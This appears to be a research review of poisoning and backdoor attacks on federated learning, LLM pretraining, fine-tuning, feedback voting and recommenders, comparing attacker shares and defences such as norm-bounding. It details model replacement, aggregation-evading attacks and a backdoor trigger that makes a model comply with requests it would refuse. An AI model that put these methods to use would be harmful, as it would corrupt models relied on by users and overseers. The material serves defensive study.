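When 50 clients are sampled per round, an attacker who controls 0.01% of all clients takes part in about one round in 200, and one who controls 1% takes part in about 40% of rounds. If every client takes part in every round, sampling gives no protection, and one malicious hospital in a group of 50 can affect every round.

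Sampling also makes it unlikely that attackers will make up a large share of a round. If 1% of all clients are malicious and the server picks 50, the chance that at least 10 of them (20%) are malicious is less than one in ten billion. The attacks on robust rules described earlier needed 20% or more of the updates, so they would almost never have enough malicious clients to work.

However, the table shows that the protection weakens as rounds get larger. Shejwalkar and colleagues used 25 or 50 clients per round in their phone-style experiments, but they note that real rounds can have up to 5,000. At that size, an attacker at the 0.01% ceiling has at least one client in 39% of rounds, the same share as an attacker who controls 1% of clients when rounds have 50. This matters a lot for plain averaging, because one malicious update can do unlimited damage.

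### What happened with plain averaging

Companies keep their federated data private, so Shejwalkar and colleagues built their experiments from three public datasets. They created 34,000 clients from FEMNIST, which contains characters handwritten by 3,400 people, by splitting each person's data into ten parts. They divided CIFAR10, a collection of small photos, among 1,000 clients, and Purchase, a set of shopping records, among 5,000. In all three datasets, the data differed from client to client.

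In the data poisoning attacks, the malicious clients trained normally but on wrong labels. In one version, they changed labels by a fixed rule, so with ten classes, class 0 became 9 and class 1 became 8. In the other, they trained a stand-in model and gave each example the label that model scored as least likely.

For model poisoning, a malicious client trained the model to increase its error, then scaled up the resulting update. Under plain averaging, the attacker can multiply the update by as much as $10^{20}$.

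The table shows the accuracy of plain averaging with and without an attack, in per cent:

| Dataset | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

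Shejwalkar and colleagues give two conflicting sets of FEMNIST figures in their manuscript for the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Their introduction reports a loss of 2 percentage points from data poisoning and 10 from model poisoning, while their results section reports losses of about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning, starting from 82.3%. The table uses the introduction's figures because only they cover all three datasets, but for FEMNIST it is safer to assume a loss of 2 to 5 points from data poisoning and 2 to 10 from model poisoning.

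Some of these shares also amount to less than one client. On CIFAR10, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, and on Purchase it is half a client. The researchers presumably drew malicious participants at random at that rate in each round instead of marking particular clients as malicious. A real system with 1,000 clients has either no malicious clients or at least 0.1%.

A more serious problem is that they measured the damage by comparing the highest accuracy the model reached in training without an attack with the highest it reached under attack. They observe that, with plain averaging, a single selected attacker stops the model from learning further. At 0.01% malicious clients and 50 clients per round, the first attacker would be selected after about 200 rounds on average, and about 92% of 500-round runs would include at least one. In most runs, therefore, the model probably did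 well until an attacker was selected and was ruined afterwards, but the table shows only its highest accuracy.

A company could recover from this by saving old versions of the model, testing them and going back to the best one. It could also reject an update that is $10^{20}$ times too large. But a company that released the model from the last round would probably release a broken one.

With 5,000 clients per round, the expected wait for the first attacker drops from 200 rounds to about 2.5. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that picking more clients per round made model poisoning more damaging under plain averaging, which fits this calculation. The good results for plain averaging therefore depend on having few clients per round and a small share of malicious clients, and we shouldn't expect them to hold in the largest systems.

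### Norm-bounding and other robust rules

The case for robust rules is much stronger. The simplest one that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested is norm-bounding, which limits the length of each update. The server chooses a limit $\tau$ and shrinks any update $u$ that is longer than this:

$$u \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\tau}{\lVert u \rVert}\,u \qquad \text{if } \lVert u \rVert > \tau$$

The server then averages all the updates. In the earlier example with nine honest clients sending 1 and an attacker sending −59, plain averaging gave −5. With a limit of 1, the server shrinks the −59 to −1, and the average is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. The attacker can still pull the model in the wrong direction, but no harder than one honest client can pull it.

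Shejwalkar and colleagues compared norm-bounding with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. Within the practical ceilings, no attack they tried lowered accuracy by more than 1 point under any of the three rules on any dataset. Even when 1% of clients were malicious, the loss was below 1 point in most settings. The number of clients per round made no noticeable difference, because larger rounds bring in more honest clients along with the malicious ones.

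An attacker might do more harm by poisoning the model slowly over a long period. One study tested this by running the strongest model poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, ten times the study's own ceiling on that share. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, while norm-bounding lost less than 5 points.

When 10% of clients were malicious, the more sophisticated rules had no clear advantage. Attacks on FEMNIST did more damage to the trimmed mean than to norm-bounding, and on CIFAR10 the two did about equally well. This is surprising because the trimmed mean, unlike norm-bounding, has a theoretical guarantee at that share.

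The comparison may even favour the sophisticated rules. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean as using the number of malicious clients in the round, which a real server would have to guess. Norm-bounding needs only a limit on the length of each update, and the researchers assumed that the attacker knew this limit and sent updates of exactly that length.

Norm-bounding also takes little computation, because the server checks each update only once. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, so 5,000 clients require about 12.5 million comparisons of very long lists of numbers. With no attack, norm-bounding and the trimmed mean both matched plain averaging's 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR10, and Multi-Krum reached 86.2%. The original Krum, which uses only one client's update in each round, reached 46.9%.

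### Limiting how much data each client can use

In the data poisoning attacks on plain averaging, each malicious client trained on about 1,000 times as many examples as an honest client. A malicious FEMNIST client used 20,000 examples, compared with about 20 for an honest one, and a malicious CIFAR10 client used 50,000, compared with 50. The CIFAR10 figure equals the number of images held by all the honest clients together. The attackers made the extra examples by adding random noise to copies of the data they had.

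More mislabelled data makes the attack stronger because training moves the malicious client's model further from its starting point, so the client sends a larger update. The original federated averaging formula also weights each client's update by the amount of data it trained on, so the extra data gives the attacker more influence over the shared model.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the average client's data a realistic upper limit for a malicious client, because a phone can't process more in a short round. When they limited malicious clients to this amount, data poisoning did negligible damage under the robust rules. With plain averaging, the damage depended on the dataset, but it was also negligible on FEMNIST and CIFAR10. They conclude that a simple cap on each client's data is a highly effective defence against untargeted data poisoning.

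The server can't see the data, so the software on the phone has to enforce such a cap. An attacker who has broken into the phone can ignore the cap, so it does nothing against model poisoning. A company that collects ratings or verdicts on its own servers can enforce a cap itself, because it can count each contributor's records.

More bad data helps the attacker only up to a point. Multi-Krum discards most updates from clients that train on even slightly more mislabelled data than an honest client has. The attackers got past it only by training on small amounts of it, around 10 examples in one FEMNIST test, which made their updates look more normal.

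### When the clients are organisations

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had no effect in a cross-silo system, even with plain averaging. But the attackers in this experiment were individual users, such as customers of a bank, who gave bad data to an otherwise honest member organisation.

The experiment had 50 organisations, and each compromised user contributed 100 times the average amount of data. The researchers either spread these users evenly across the organisations or concentrated them in a few. For example, 50 compromised users could be split one per organisation or all placed in the same one. The honest users in each organisation outweighed the compromised users when they were spread out, and the other organisations outweighed them when they were concentrated. The researchers assumed that organisations don't check their users' data for wrong labels, which made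 the attack easier.

They didn't test attacks in which an organisation itself sends malicious updates, because they consider this impractical. Members have signed contracts and risk a lawsuit if they poison the model. Professionals maintain the members' software, and an outsider would have to break into a company such as a bank and stay unnoticed for many rounds, which is harder than stealing data once. Several members might collude, but each would have to accept the legal risk.

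These are reasons to expect attacks to be rare, but they don't limit the damage if one happens. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single malicious organisation can set a plain average to anything it likes. Sampling won't keep that organisation out of any round. The argument that attacks will be rare also depends on how carefully the members were chosen, so it is much more convincing for ten hospitals that negotiated a contract than for a service that anyone with a credit card can join. Whether a security vendor's customers resemble silos or phones is a separate question.

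### Fake clients

Some later researchers accepted that breaking into a large share of phones is unrealistic and looked for a cheaper way to control a large share of clients. In 2022, Cao and Gong proposed MPAF, an attack in which all the malicious clients are fake. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) explains that an attacker can run such clients in emulators or virtual machines at fairly low cost.

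This challenges the assumption that providers have Sybil identities under control. In a system with a million phones, 0.01% is only 100 clients. If the server accepts emulated phones, an attacker could exceed that ceiling with modest resources. If it reliably checks that each client is a real device running unmodified software, the attacker has to buy or hijack phones instead. Mouri and colleagues agree that client verification can limit this kind of attack.

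The published tests of MPAF that follow use a very large number of fakes. Xie, Fang and Gong (2025), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, used 20 fake clients for every 100 genuine ones, which makes about 17% of all clients fake. They found MPAF less effective than it could be and designed a successor, PoisonedFL. Mouri and colleagues compared both attacks with their own, XFED, at a malicious share of 20%. These are their results on MNIST, the handwritten digits, in a cross-silo system:

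| Rule | Accuracy with no attack (%) | Points lost to MPAF | Points lost to PoisonedFL | Points lost to XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.0 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7 | 5.6 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| FLAME | 93.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 79.2 |
| FLTrust | 95.5 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

With 20% fake clients, MPAF makes a plainly averaged model useless, but it lowers accuracy by about 3 to 6 points when the server uses robust aggregation rules.

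### Attackers who work alone

XFED is meant to solve a different problem for the attacker. In most model poisoning attacks, the malicious clients share information and send matching updates, so they need a command server or some other way to communicate. That costs money to run, and defenders may detect the traffic or shut down the server. With XFED, malware infects many devices, and each infected device then works out its own malicious update without contacting the others:

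1. It computes an honest update from the data on the device.
2. It looks at how much the shared model changed from round to round in the past, and uses this to estimate how far an update can stray without looking suspicious.
3. It pushes its honest update that far in a harmful direction and sends the result.

For step 2, the device takes the median of each weight's past changes and adds a multiple of their typical (median) deviation from it. If a weight changed by 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 over five rounds, the median is 0.10 and the typical deviation is 0.01. Mouri and colleagues used a multiple of 4, which gives 0.14 for this weight. Combining these values over all weights gives the size of the push.

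The XFED experiments on MNIST varied the malicious share of clients from 1% to 30%. A 5% share was enough to break five newer defences, including FLAME, which was built to stop backdoors. Attacks from earlier research needed about 20% to do similar damage. XFED did far less damage to Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, as the table shows.

However, the range from 1% to 30% comes from a cross-silo system, and even 1% is 100 times the ceiling for model poisoning. Mouri and colleagues also simulated a cross-device system with 50,000 clients, 500 of them sampled per round, and XFED again did more damage than the other attacks in almost all cases. But their standard malicious share of 20% would mean 10,000 infected devices in a system of that size. Each round would then include about 100 malicious clients, so sampling would offer little protection.

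The attack may also be harder to carry out on phones than the simulation suggests. An infected device has to see a series of shared models to estimate how much they change, and Mouri and colleagues assume that the server sends the model to all clients in every round. In a large phone system, only the selected clients receive the latest model, and a given phone may be selected once or never. An infected phone that can't communicate with the others would then have nothing to compare. The assumption that every client receives every model fits a group of organisations better, but in a group of 50 companies, malware would have to infect the training systems of 10 to reach a 20% share.

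### Poisoning with correct data

*BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) describes an attack that uses unaltered, correctly labelled data. A malicious client keeps training on whichever of its own examples are hardest for the model. The model gets better at these examples but worse at others it had already learned, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The client's training looks normal because its error on its own data is low.

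In the simpler version, the client uses a stand-in model to rank its examples by difficulty and trains on the hardest ones (64 in the main experiments). In the other version, a small program learns by trial and error to pick examples that make the model do well in training but badly on new data.

Liu and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. With plain averaging and 10% malicious clients, the attack reduced a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.1% to 39.8%. With 5% malicious clients, it reduced accuracy by 7 to 9 points, depending on the version of the attack. The robust rules reduced the damage by only about half. At 10% malicious clients, the stronger version still lowered accuracy by about 10 points with the trimmed mean and 9 with Krum or FLTrust. A cap on each client's data wouldn't help, because the attack needs no extra data.

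*BadSampler* presents these as production settings and cites *Back to the Drawing Board* as their source, but its ceiling for data poisoning is 10%, compared with 0.1% in the earlier paper. With 10 malicious clients out of 100, about two thirds of rounds include at least one, and each one supplies a tenth of that round's updates. The experiments show that correct data can get past robust rules, but they don't show that this would work at the shares *Back to the Drawing Board* describes as realistic.

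Calling this data poisoning is also debatable, because the attacker leaves the data unchanged but has to replace the part of the training software that selects examples. On a phone, this would probably require the same kind of break-in as model poisoning, for which the proposed ceiling is 0.01%.

### What the two sides still disagree about

Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. Part of their disagreement with Shejwalkar and colleagues comes from how the two groups measure damage. Mouri and colleagues average accuracy over the last 10% of rounds, so a model that collapses halfway through training gets a very low score. Shejwalkar and colleagues would score the same model by its best round. The average over the final rounds is more informative for a company that releases whatever model it has at the end.

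Mouri et al. and Liu et al. are closer on robust rules than they seem. Mouri et al. recommend FLTrust if the server has a small trusted dataset, and Multi-Krum otherwise, as long as fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. They warn that FLTrust depends heavily on the trusted data. In their test on the Purchase dataset, making the trusted data less balanced reduced the model's accuracy from 73.9% to 61.9%. Neither group lists norm-bounding among the defences it tested, so this rule, which takes little computation and did well against older attacks, still needs to be tested against these newer ones.

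The main dispute is about what share of clients an attacker can control. Mouri and colleagues argue that ordinary malware could compromise a significant share without coordination, and cite known cases such as Triada, which infected Android phones, and Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment. These cases show that malware can spread quietly and change what a device does, but none was an attack on federated learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on expert judgement and the cost of running a botnet. Neither side has measured how many clients in a working federated system are malicious, or how many fake clients its checks would let in.

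## How few contributors can plant one chosen error?

An attacker usually needs fewer contributors to plant one chosen error than to make the whole model worse. Few honest clients have data that contradicts the error, so their updates do little to undo it. The error also barely changes the model's overall accuracy, so the company has no obvious reason to look for it.

Suppose one weight in an image model matters only for pictures of purple cars, and 99 of 100 clients have no such pictures. Their training doesn't change that weight, so they each send a change of 0. If the remaining client is an attacker who sends a change of 1 every round, the average moves the weight by 0.01 per round, or by 1 after 100 rounds. Honest clients with pictures of purple cars would move it back each round.

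Real networks use most of their weights for many kinds of input, so ordinary training gradually disturbs a planted error. In some models, though, it disturbs the error much less. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues attacked a word-prediction model in which 94% of the weights belonged to individual words. Clients changed only the weights of words that appeared in their own data, so honest clients rarely changed the weights for a rare phrase.

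### Model replacement

Training one client on wrong examples does little in federated learning, because the server averages its update with many others and the model soon forgets what remains. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore had the attacker enlarge the update so that it survives the averaging. They called this model replacement. Their server updates the shared model as follows:

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

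Here $G^t$ is the shared model in round $t$, $L_i^{t+1}$ is the model that client $i$ returns, $m$ is the number of clients in the round and $n$ is the number in the whole system. The server's learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far the model moves in each round.

The attacker controls client $m$. He has taken the current shared model and trained it on a mixture of ordinary and wrong examples, which gives him a model $X$ that works normally apart from the planted error. To make $X$ the next shared model, he sets $G^{t+1} = X$ and solves for what he has to send:

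$$\tilde{L}_m^{t+1} = \frac{n}{\eta}X - \left(\frac{n}{\eta} - 1\right)G^t - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right) \;\approx\; \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^t\right) + G^t$$

Blanchard and colleagues used the same algebra to show that one client can control an average, but their attacker had to know every other client's update. The approximation on the right removes that requirement, because the honest updates roughly cancel out once the model has nearly finished learning.

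Suppose ten clients all take part in every round, with $\eta = 1$, so that $n/\eta = 10$. One weight in the shared model is 2.0 and the attacker wants it to be 2.3. He multiplies the difference of 0.3 by ten, adds the result to the current weight, and sends 5.0. If the nine honest changes add up to 0.04, the new weight is 2.0 + (3.0 + 0.04) / 10 = 2.304, which is close to his target. Early in training, the honest clients might each raise the weight by 0.2. Their changes would then add up to 1.8, and the new weight would be 2.48.

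### One client in one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks. In the first, they divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, among 100 clients, and the attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds. In the second, each client was a Reddit user, and the attacker wanted the model to suggest a particular word after a particular phrase, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

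| | Photos | Word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 | 83,293 |
| Clients per round | 10 | 100 |
| Success right after one attacker takes part in one round | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Malicious share of clients, with model replacement | 1% | 0.01% |
| Malicious share for a similar result, with data poisoning | 20% | 2.5% |

The last two rows come from tests in which the server picked clients at random over 100 rounds. In the word-prediction task, 0.01% is about 8 people. They achieved a mean success rate of 50%, which is high for a model that normally predicts the right word about 20% of the time. Model replacement needed far fewer people than data poisoning on this task. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give two figures for data poisoning, 2.5% of clients in their results, which would be about 2,000 people, and 400 people in their introduction.

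When 8 of 83,293 clients are malicious, the server picks one of them about once in 100 rounds. A planted error that lasted a single round would have a mean success rate of around 1%, so these errors must have lasted much longer. One of the weaker errors, which used a common phrase, still worked more than 20 rounds after a single attack. Errors planted very early in training faded quickly because the honest clients were still making large changes to the model.

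Rare phrases were also easier to attack. To plant "delicious", the attacker needed an update of length 53.3 when the phrase ended in "is", which occurs 8.6 million times in the Reddit data, but only 26.7 when it ended in "tastes", which occurs about 11,000 times.

The photo experiment was a fairly easy test for the attacker, who had all the training pictures with the chosen feature (green paint, racing stripes or a striped wall behind the car). The researchers measured success on altered copies of just three other pictures per feature. They report that the attack also works when honest clients have similar pictures, but that the error fades from the model sooner.

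The 0.01% result is more worrying because it matches the upper limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues later proposed for model poisoning on phones. An attacker within that limit can therefore still plant a single error, at least under plain averaging.

### One client out of ten

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tested a system of ten clients, one of them malicious, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The malicious client multiplied its update by ten to make the shared model classify one particular sandal as a sneaker. The model did so with 93% confidence by the third round and 99% by the fourth. It still did well on the other pictures, and one wrong answer among the 10,000 test images lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

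The malicious client made up a tenth of this system and took part in every round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that the method depends on this, whereas their own method, model replacement, works in a single round. Bhagoji and colleagues reply that model replacement doesn't work until the model has nearly finished training. An organisation in a small consortium can use either method, because it takes part in every round and can wait, but a phone that the server picks only once can't choose when it takes part.

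The attack worked only if the malicious client enlarged its update. When the client trained on 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal but sent a normal-sized update, the attack failed completely. Bhagoji and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on ordinary training, where one party holds all the data and around 50 poisoned examples were enough.

A server that checked each update separately could have caught the simple version of the attack, because the malicious client's own model was much less accurate than the shared one. When the attacker instead alternated between training its model to make the chosen error and training it to look normal, it passed the researchers' checks in almost every round.

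Robust aggregation didn't stop the attack either. Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. With the coordinate-wise median, the attacker didn't need to enlarge the malicious update, and the model misclassified the sandal with about 90% confidence in 11 of 14 rounds. The model remained accurate overall, which is what both rules were meant to ensure.

### Limits on the length of an update

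Model replacement depends on sending a very long update, so the obvious defence is norm-bounding, which Shejwalkar and colleagues later tested against general damage. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested norm-bounding on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike in the earlier experiments, honest clients could have correctly labelled examples of the same 7s.

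Without a defence, the attack's success depended heavily on the share of clients that were malicious. The researchers compared a share of 3.3%, which put about one malicious client in every round, with 0.33%, which put about one in every ten rounds. They concluded that the attack weakens once fewer than 1% of clients are malicious. The attack also got harder as they added more writers whose 7s the model had to misread.

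They then limited the length of each update and assumed that the attacker knew the limit. If 30 clients have equal amounts of data, an attacker who sends an update of the maximum length moves the average by a thirtieth of that limit:

| Limit on each update | Most that one attacker can move the model in a round | Result with one attacker in every round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | Attack still works |
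| 5 | 0.17 | Attack still works, but adding a little random noise weakens it |
| 3 | 0.10 | Attack largely fails |

In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2, so a limit of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged and had almost no effect on general accuracy.

This defence is also easier than Krum or the median to combine with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that many federated systems use. Secure aggregation shows the server only the total of the updates, so that it can't work out a client's private data from its update. The server then can't compare updates, which Krum and the median require. A length limit needs only a proof from each client that its update is short enough, although Sun and colleagues note that researchers were still working on how to do this efficiently.

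Bagdasaryan and colleagues had been less optimistic about limiting update length and adding noise. In their word-prediction test with 1,000 clients per round, the attack still worked when at least 50 were malicious, and settings strict enough to stop it also made the model much less accurate. But 50 clients, or 5% of a round, is a lot of attackers for a phone system. Planting five of the ten phrases also required a longer update than the limit of 15 used in part of the test, which suggests the limit made the attack harder.

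*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports a repeat of Sun and colleagues' tests that included text datasets. With a limit of 10, the attacker still succeeded about 60% to 70% of the time on three tasks with Reddit comments. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled as positive or negative, the success rate was about 43% with a limit of 15, and adding noise reduced it to about 35%. These results show that a company can't assume a limit that works for one model will work for another. They don't show that text needs a limit as low as 3, because update lengths aren't directly comparable between models.

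### Errors on rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, replied that limits and noise don't stop an attacker who picks inputs that hardly any honest client has. They called these edge-case backdoors, and tested five of them:

| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes are "trucks" |
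| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | 7s from old Swedish church records are "1s" |
| Large photos (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 10 | People in certain ethnic dress get an unrelated label |
| Tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos is "negative" |
| Word prediction (Reddit) | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens end with a negative word |

Wang and colleagues report that these attacks succeeded when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious. The attacker's data had to include ordinary examples too, because training only on the rare ones worked badly.

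They give a theoretical reason why such errors fit under a length limit. Image models often give a wrong answer when somebody changes the picture very slightly. Wang and colleagues proved that, for a simplified type of network, if changes of size $\varepsilon$ to $k$ chosen inputs would fool the model, a change to the weights of one layer can produce the same errors with the inputs left alone. The size of that change is at most

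$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is larger when the network responds to the examples in more distinct ways. If $\rho$ stays the same, planting 100 times as many errors raises this maximum tenfold. An attacker with a handful of chosen inputs may therefore need only a small change, which would explain why Sun and colleagues' attack got harder with more writers. The proof establishes that such a change exists, but not that an attacker will find it by training.

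Wang and colleagues tested the attack against length limits, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and added noise, usually with one attacker in every ten rounds. An attacker who could send any update got past all five by keeping it within a carefully chosen length. An attacker who could only change the data on his device got past length limits and the geometric median. Krum stopped him on both the photos and the tweets, but Multi-Krum stopped him only on the photos.

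The attack weakened as honest clients held more of the same rare inputs with correct labels. It was strongest when the attacker held all of them, still fairly strong when honest clients held half, and weaker again when they held 90%. This largely reconciles the two papers. Sun and colleagues' attacker targeted ordinary 7s, so a lot of honest clients' data counteracted the attack, while Wang and colleagues' attacker chose inputs of which honest clients had almost no examples.

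Stricter defences also harmed honest clients with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave pictures of Southwest planes to ten honest clients as well as the attacker, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. In another test, one honest client had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum also excluded that client's updates, and the shared model was bad at recognizing WOW planes.

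Wang and colleagues also proved that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. In practice, a company would find the error at once if it tested its model on Southwest planes, but it is hard to know which inputs to test.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about which kind of attacker to defend against. *CARVY-FL* (2026) treats a backdoor combined with model replacement as the main threat. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic, because the attacker needs more control over the process. It considers slow poisoning over several rounds more realistic. A lone client attacking this way needs more poisoned data, which makes the client easier to detect, and the error may fade from the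 model between the client's turns.

Length limits remain a standard test for new attacks. *DOPA* (2025), which describes a backdoor that a single client can plant, includes tests with limits of 1.0 and 0.1 and with added noise. The adaptive attack by McGaughey and colleagues, described earlier, planted backdoors despite nine robust rules.

Part of the confusion comes from how researchers count attackers. In a distributed backdoor attack, each of several clients trains on one piece of a trigger, such as part of a pattern in the corner of a picture. Researchers had reported that this works better than one client training on the whole trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, point out that these comparisons also changed the number of attackers, usually from one to four.

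Lian and colleagues used 875 training runs to separate the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger among them. Going from one attacker to several, all using the whole trigger, raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the researchers tuned both versions equally. In one setting, a single attacker who took part four times achieved a success rate within 6.1 points of that of four attackers.

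The last result suggests that the number of malicious updates reaching the server matters more than the number of clients sending them. Lian and colleagues make the same point about the share of clients that are malicious, since two systems with 1% malicious clients can receive very different numbers of malicious updates. For example, the first study of distributed backdoors included every attacker in every round of its repeated attack on images. The experiments by Lian and colleagues cover only visible patterns in images and servers that start from ordinary federated averaging.

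The review also found that 12 of the 19 studies it covered don't report how long the error lasts after the attackers stop. Where researchers did measure this, the results varied a lot. One attack with 14 malicious clients still succeeded 99.5% of the time on handwritten digits after 120 rounds with only honest clients, but 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs.

### Does the share matter, or the number?

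If an attacker needs to supply 0.1% of the training data, he has to contribute ten times as much when the dataset becomes ten times larger. If he needs only a fixed number of examples, his work doesn't increase as the dataset grows, and he may have more places to insert them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this on large language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random.

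Each poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was a model that writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked on all four sizes:

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
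| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the poisoned share of the training data had mattered, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the smallest. Souly and colleagues ran each setting three times, and also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, with similar results. They measured success by how improbable the model's text became after the trigger, and in every model the improbability rose far above the level at which text visibly breaks down.

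Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text. Another possible reason, illustrated by the purple-car example, is that adding ordinary documents doesn't teach the model anything that contradicts the poisoned ones if the ordinary documents never contain the trigger.

They also tested a second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

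The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the later stage when a company trains a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Here the trigger made the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The amount of clean data had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave similar results.

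The figure of 250, however, comes from tests of one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. It isn't a general threshold, and a more complicated behaviour might take more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training that a company would normally add, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive.

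It is also a count of documents, and one person can write 250. Getting them into a training set may not be the main obstacle, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of one common training dataset, well over a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the largest model.

This result differs from that of Bhagoji and colleagues, in which 1,000 mislabelled copies of a sandal did nothing, because the contributions reached the model differently. Souly and colleagues put all the documents into one training set, so the model learned from each poisoned document directly. In the federated system, the server received the 1,000 copies as a single update and averaged it with nine honest ones. More honest clients would shrink the attacker's part of that average, but adding clean documents to a training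 set doesn't remove the poisoned ones. The number of bad records is therefore the better guide for a company that pools everyone's data and trains one model on it, at least when the error concerns inputs that the honest data doesn't cover.

### One user's votes

Some companies also train language models on their users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer. Rating an answer gives a user much less control than contributing a document, because the model writes the text and the user only judges it. It might seem that a user can at most strengthen or weaken what the model already does.

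*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how one user can get around this. The user writes a prompt that instructs the model to give sometimes a chosen answer and sometimes a different one, then upvotes the chosen answer and downvotes the others. When the company trains on these votes, the model becomes more likely to give the chosen answer even to people whose prompts contain no such instructions.

A few hundred votes had a measurable effect, even when the training data also included honest users' feedback. This fits the other experiments, since honest users who never ask about the attacker's subject cast no opposing votes. But a measurable effect is a weaker result than the near-certain success of model replacement, and the figure refers to votes, not users.

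The attack needs no access to the training system, but it assumes that the company trains on votes on answers to users' own prompts. If the company used only votes on answers to prompts it wrote itself, the attacker could not control the instructions, but the company would lose much of its feedback. Limiting votes per account would also help, unless the attacker can easily open more accounts.

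## How many fake profiles move a recommender that compares users or items?

In a recommender that compares users, 100 fake profiles among 7,463 genuine users filled more than a quarter of the average user's top 40 with films the attacker chose. Recommenders that compare items resist such attacks much better, but an attacker can still manipulate them by targeting one group of users. These findings come mostly from 2004 to 2007 and concern fairly simple systems, so they don't cover newer recommenders or attacks that use optimisation to choose the fake ratings.

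### Similar users and similar films

The earlier example with Ana simply averaged the ratings that similar users gave film D. Real systems also allow for the fact that some people give higher ratings than others, and they give more weight to closer matches. The user-based method that Lam and Riedl tested predicts user $u$'s rating of item $i$ as

$$p_{u,i} = \bar{r}_u + \frac{\sum_{v} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar{r}_v)}{\sum_{v} |w_{u,v}|}$$

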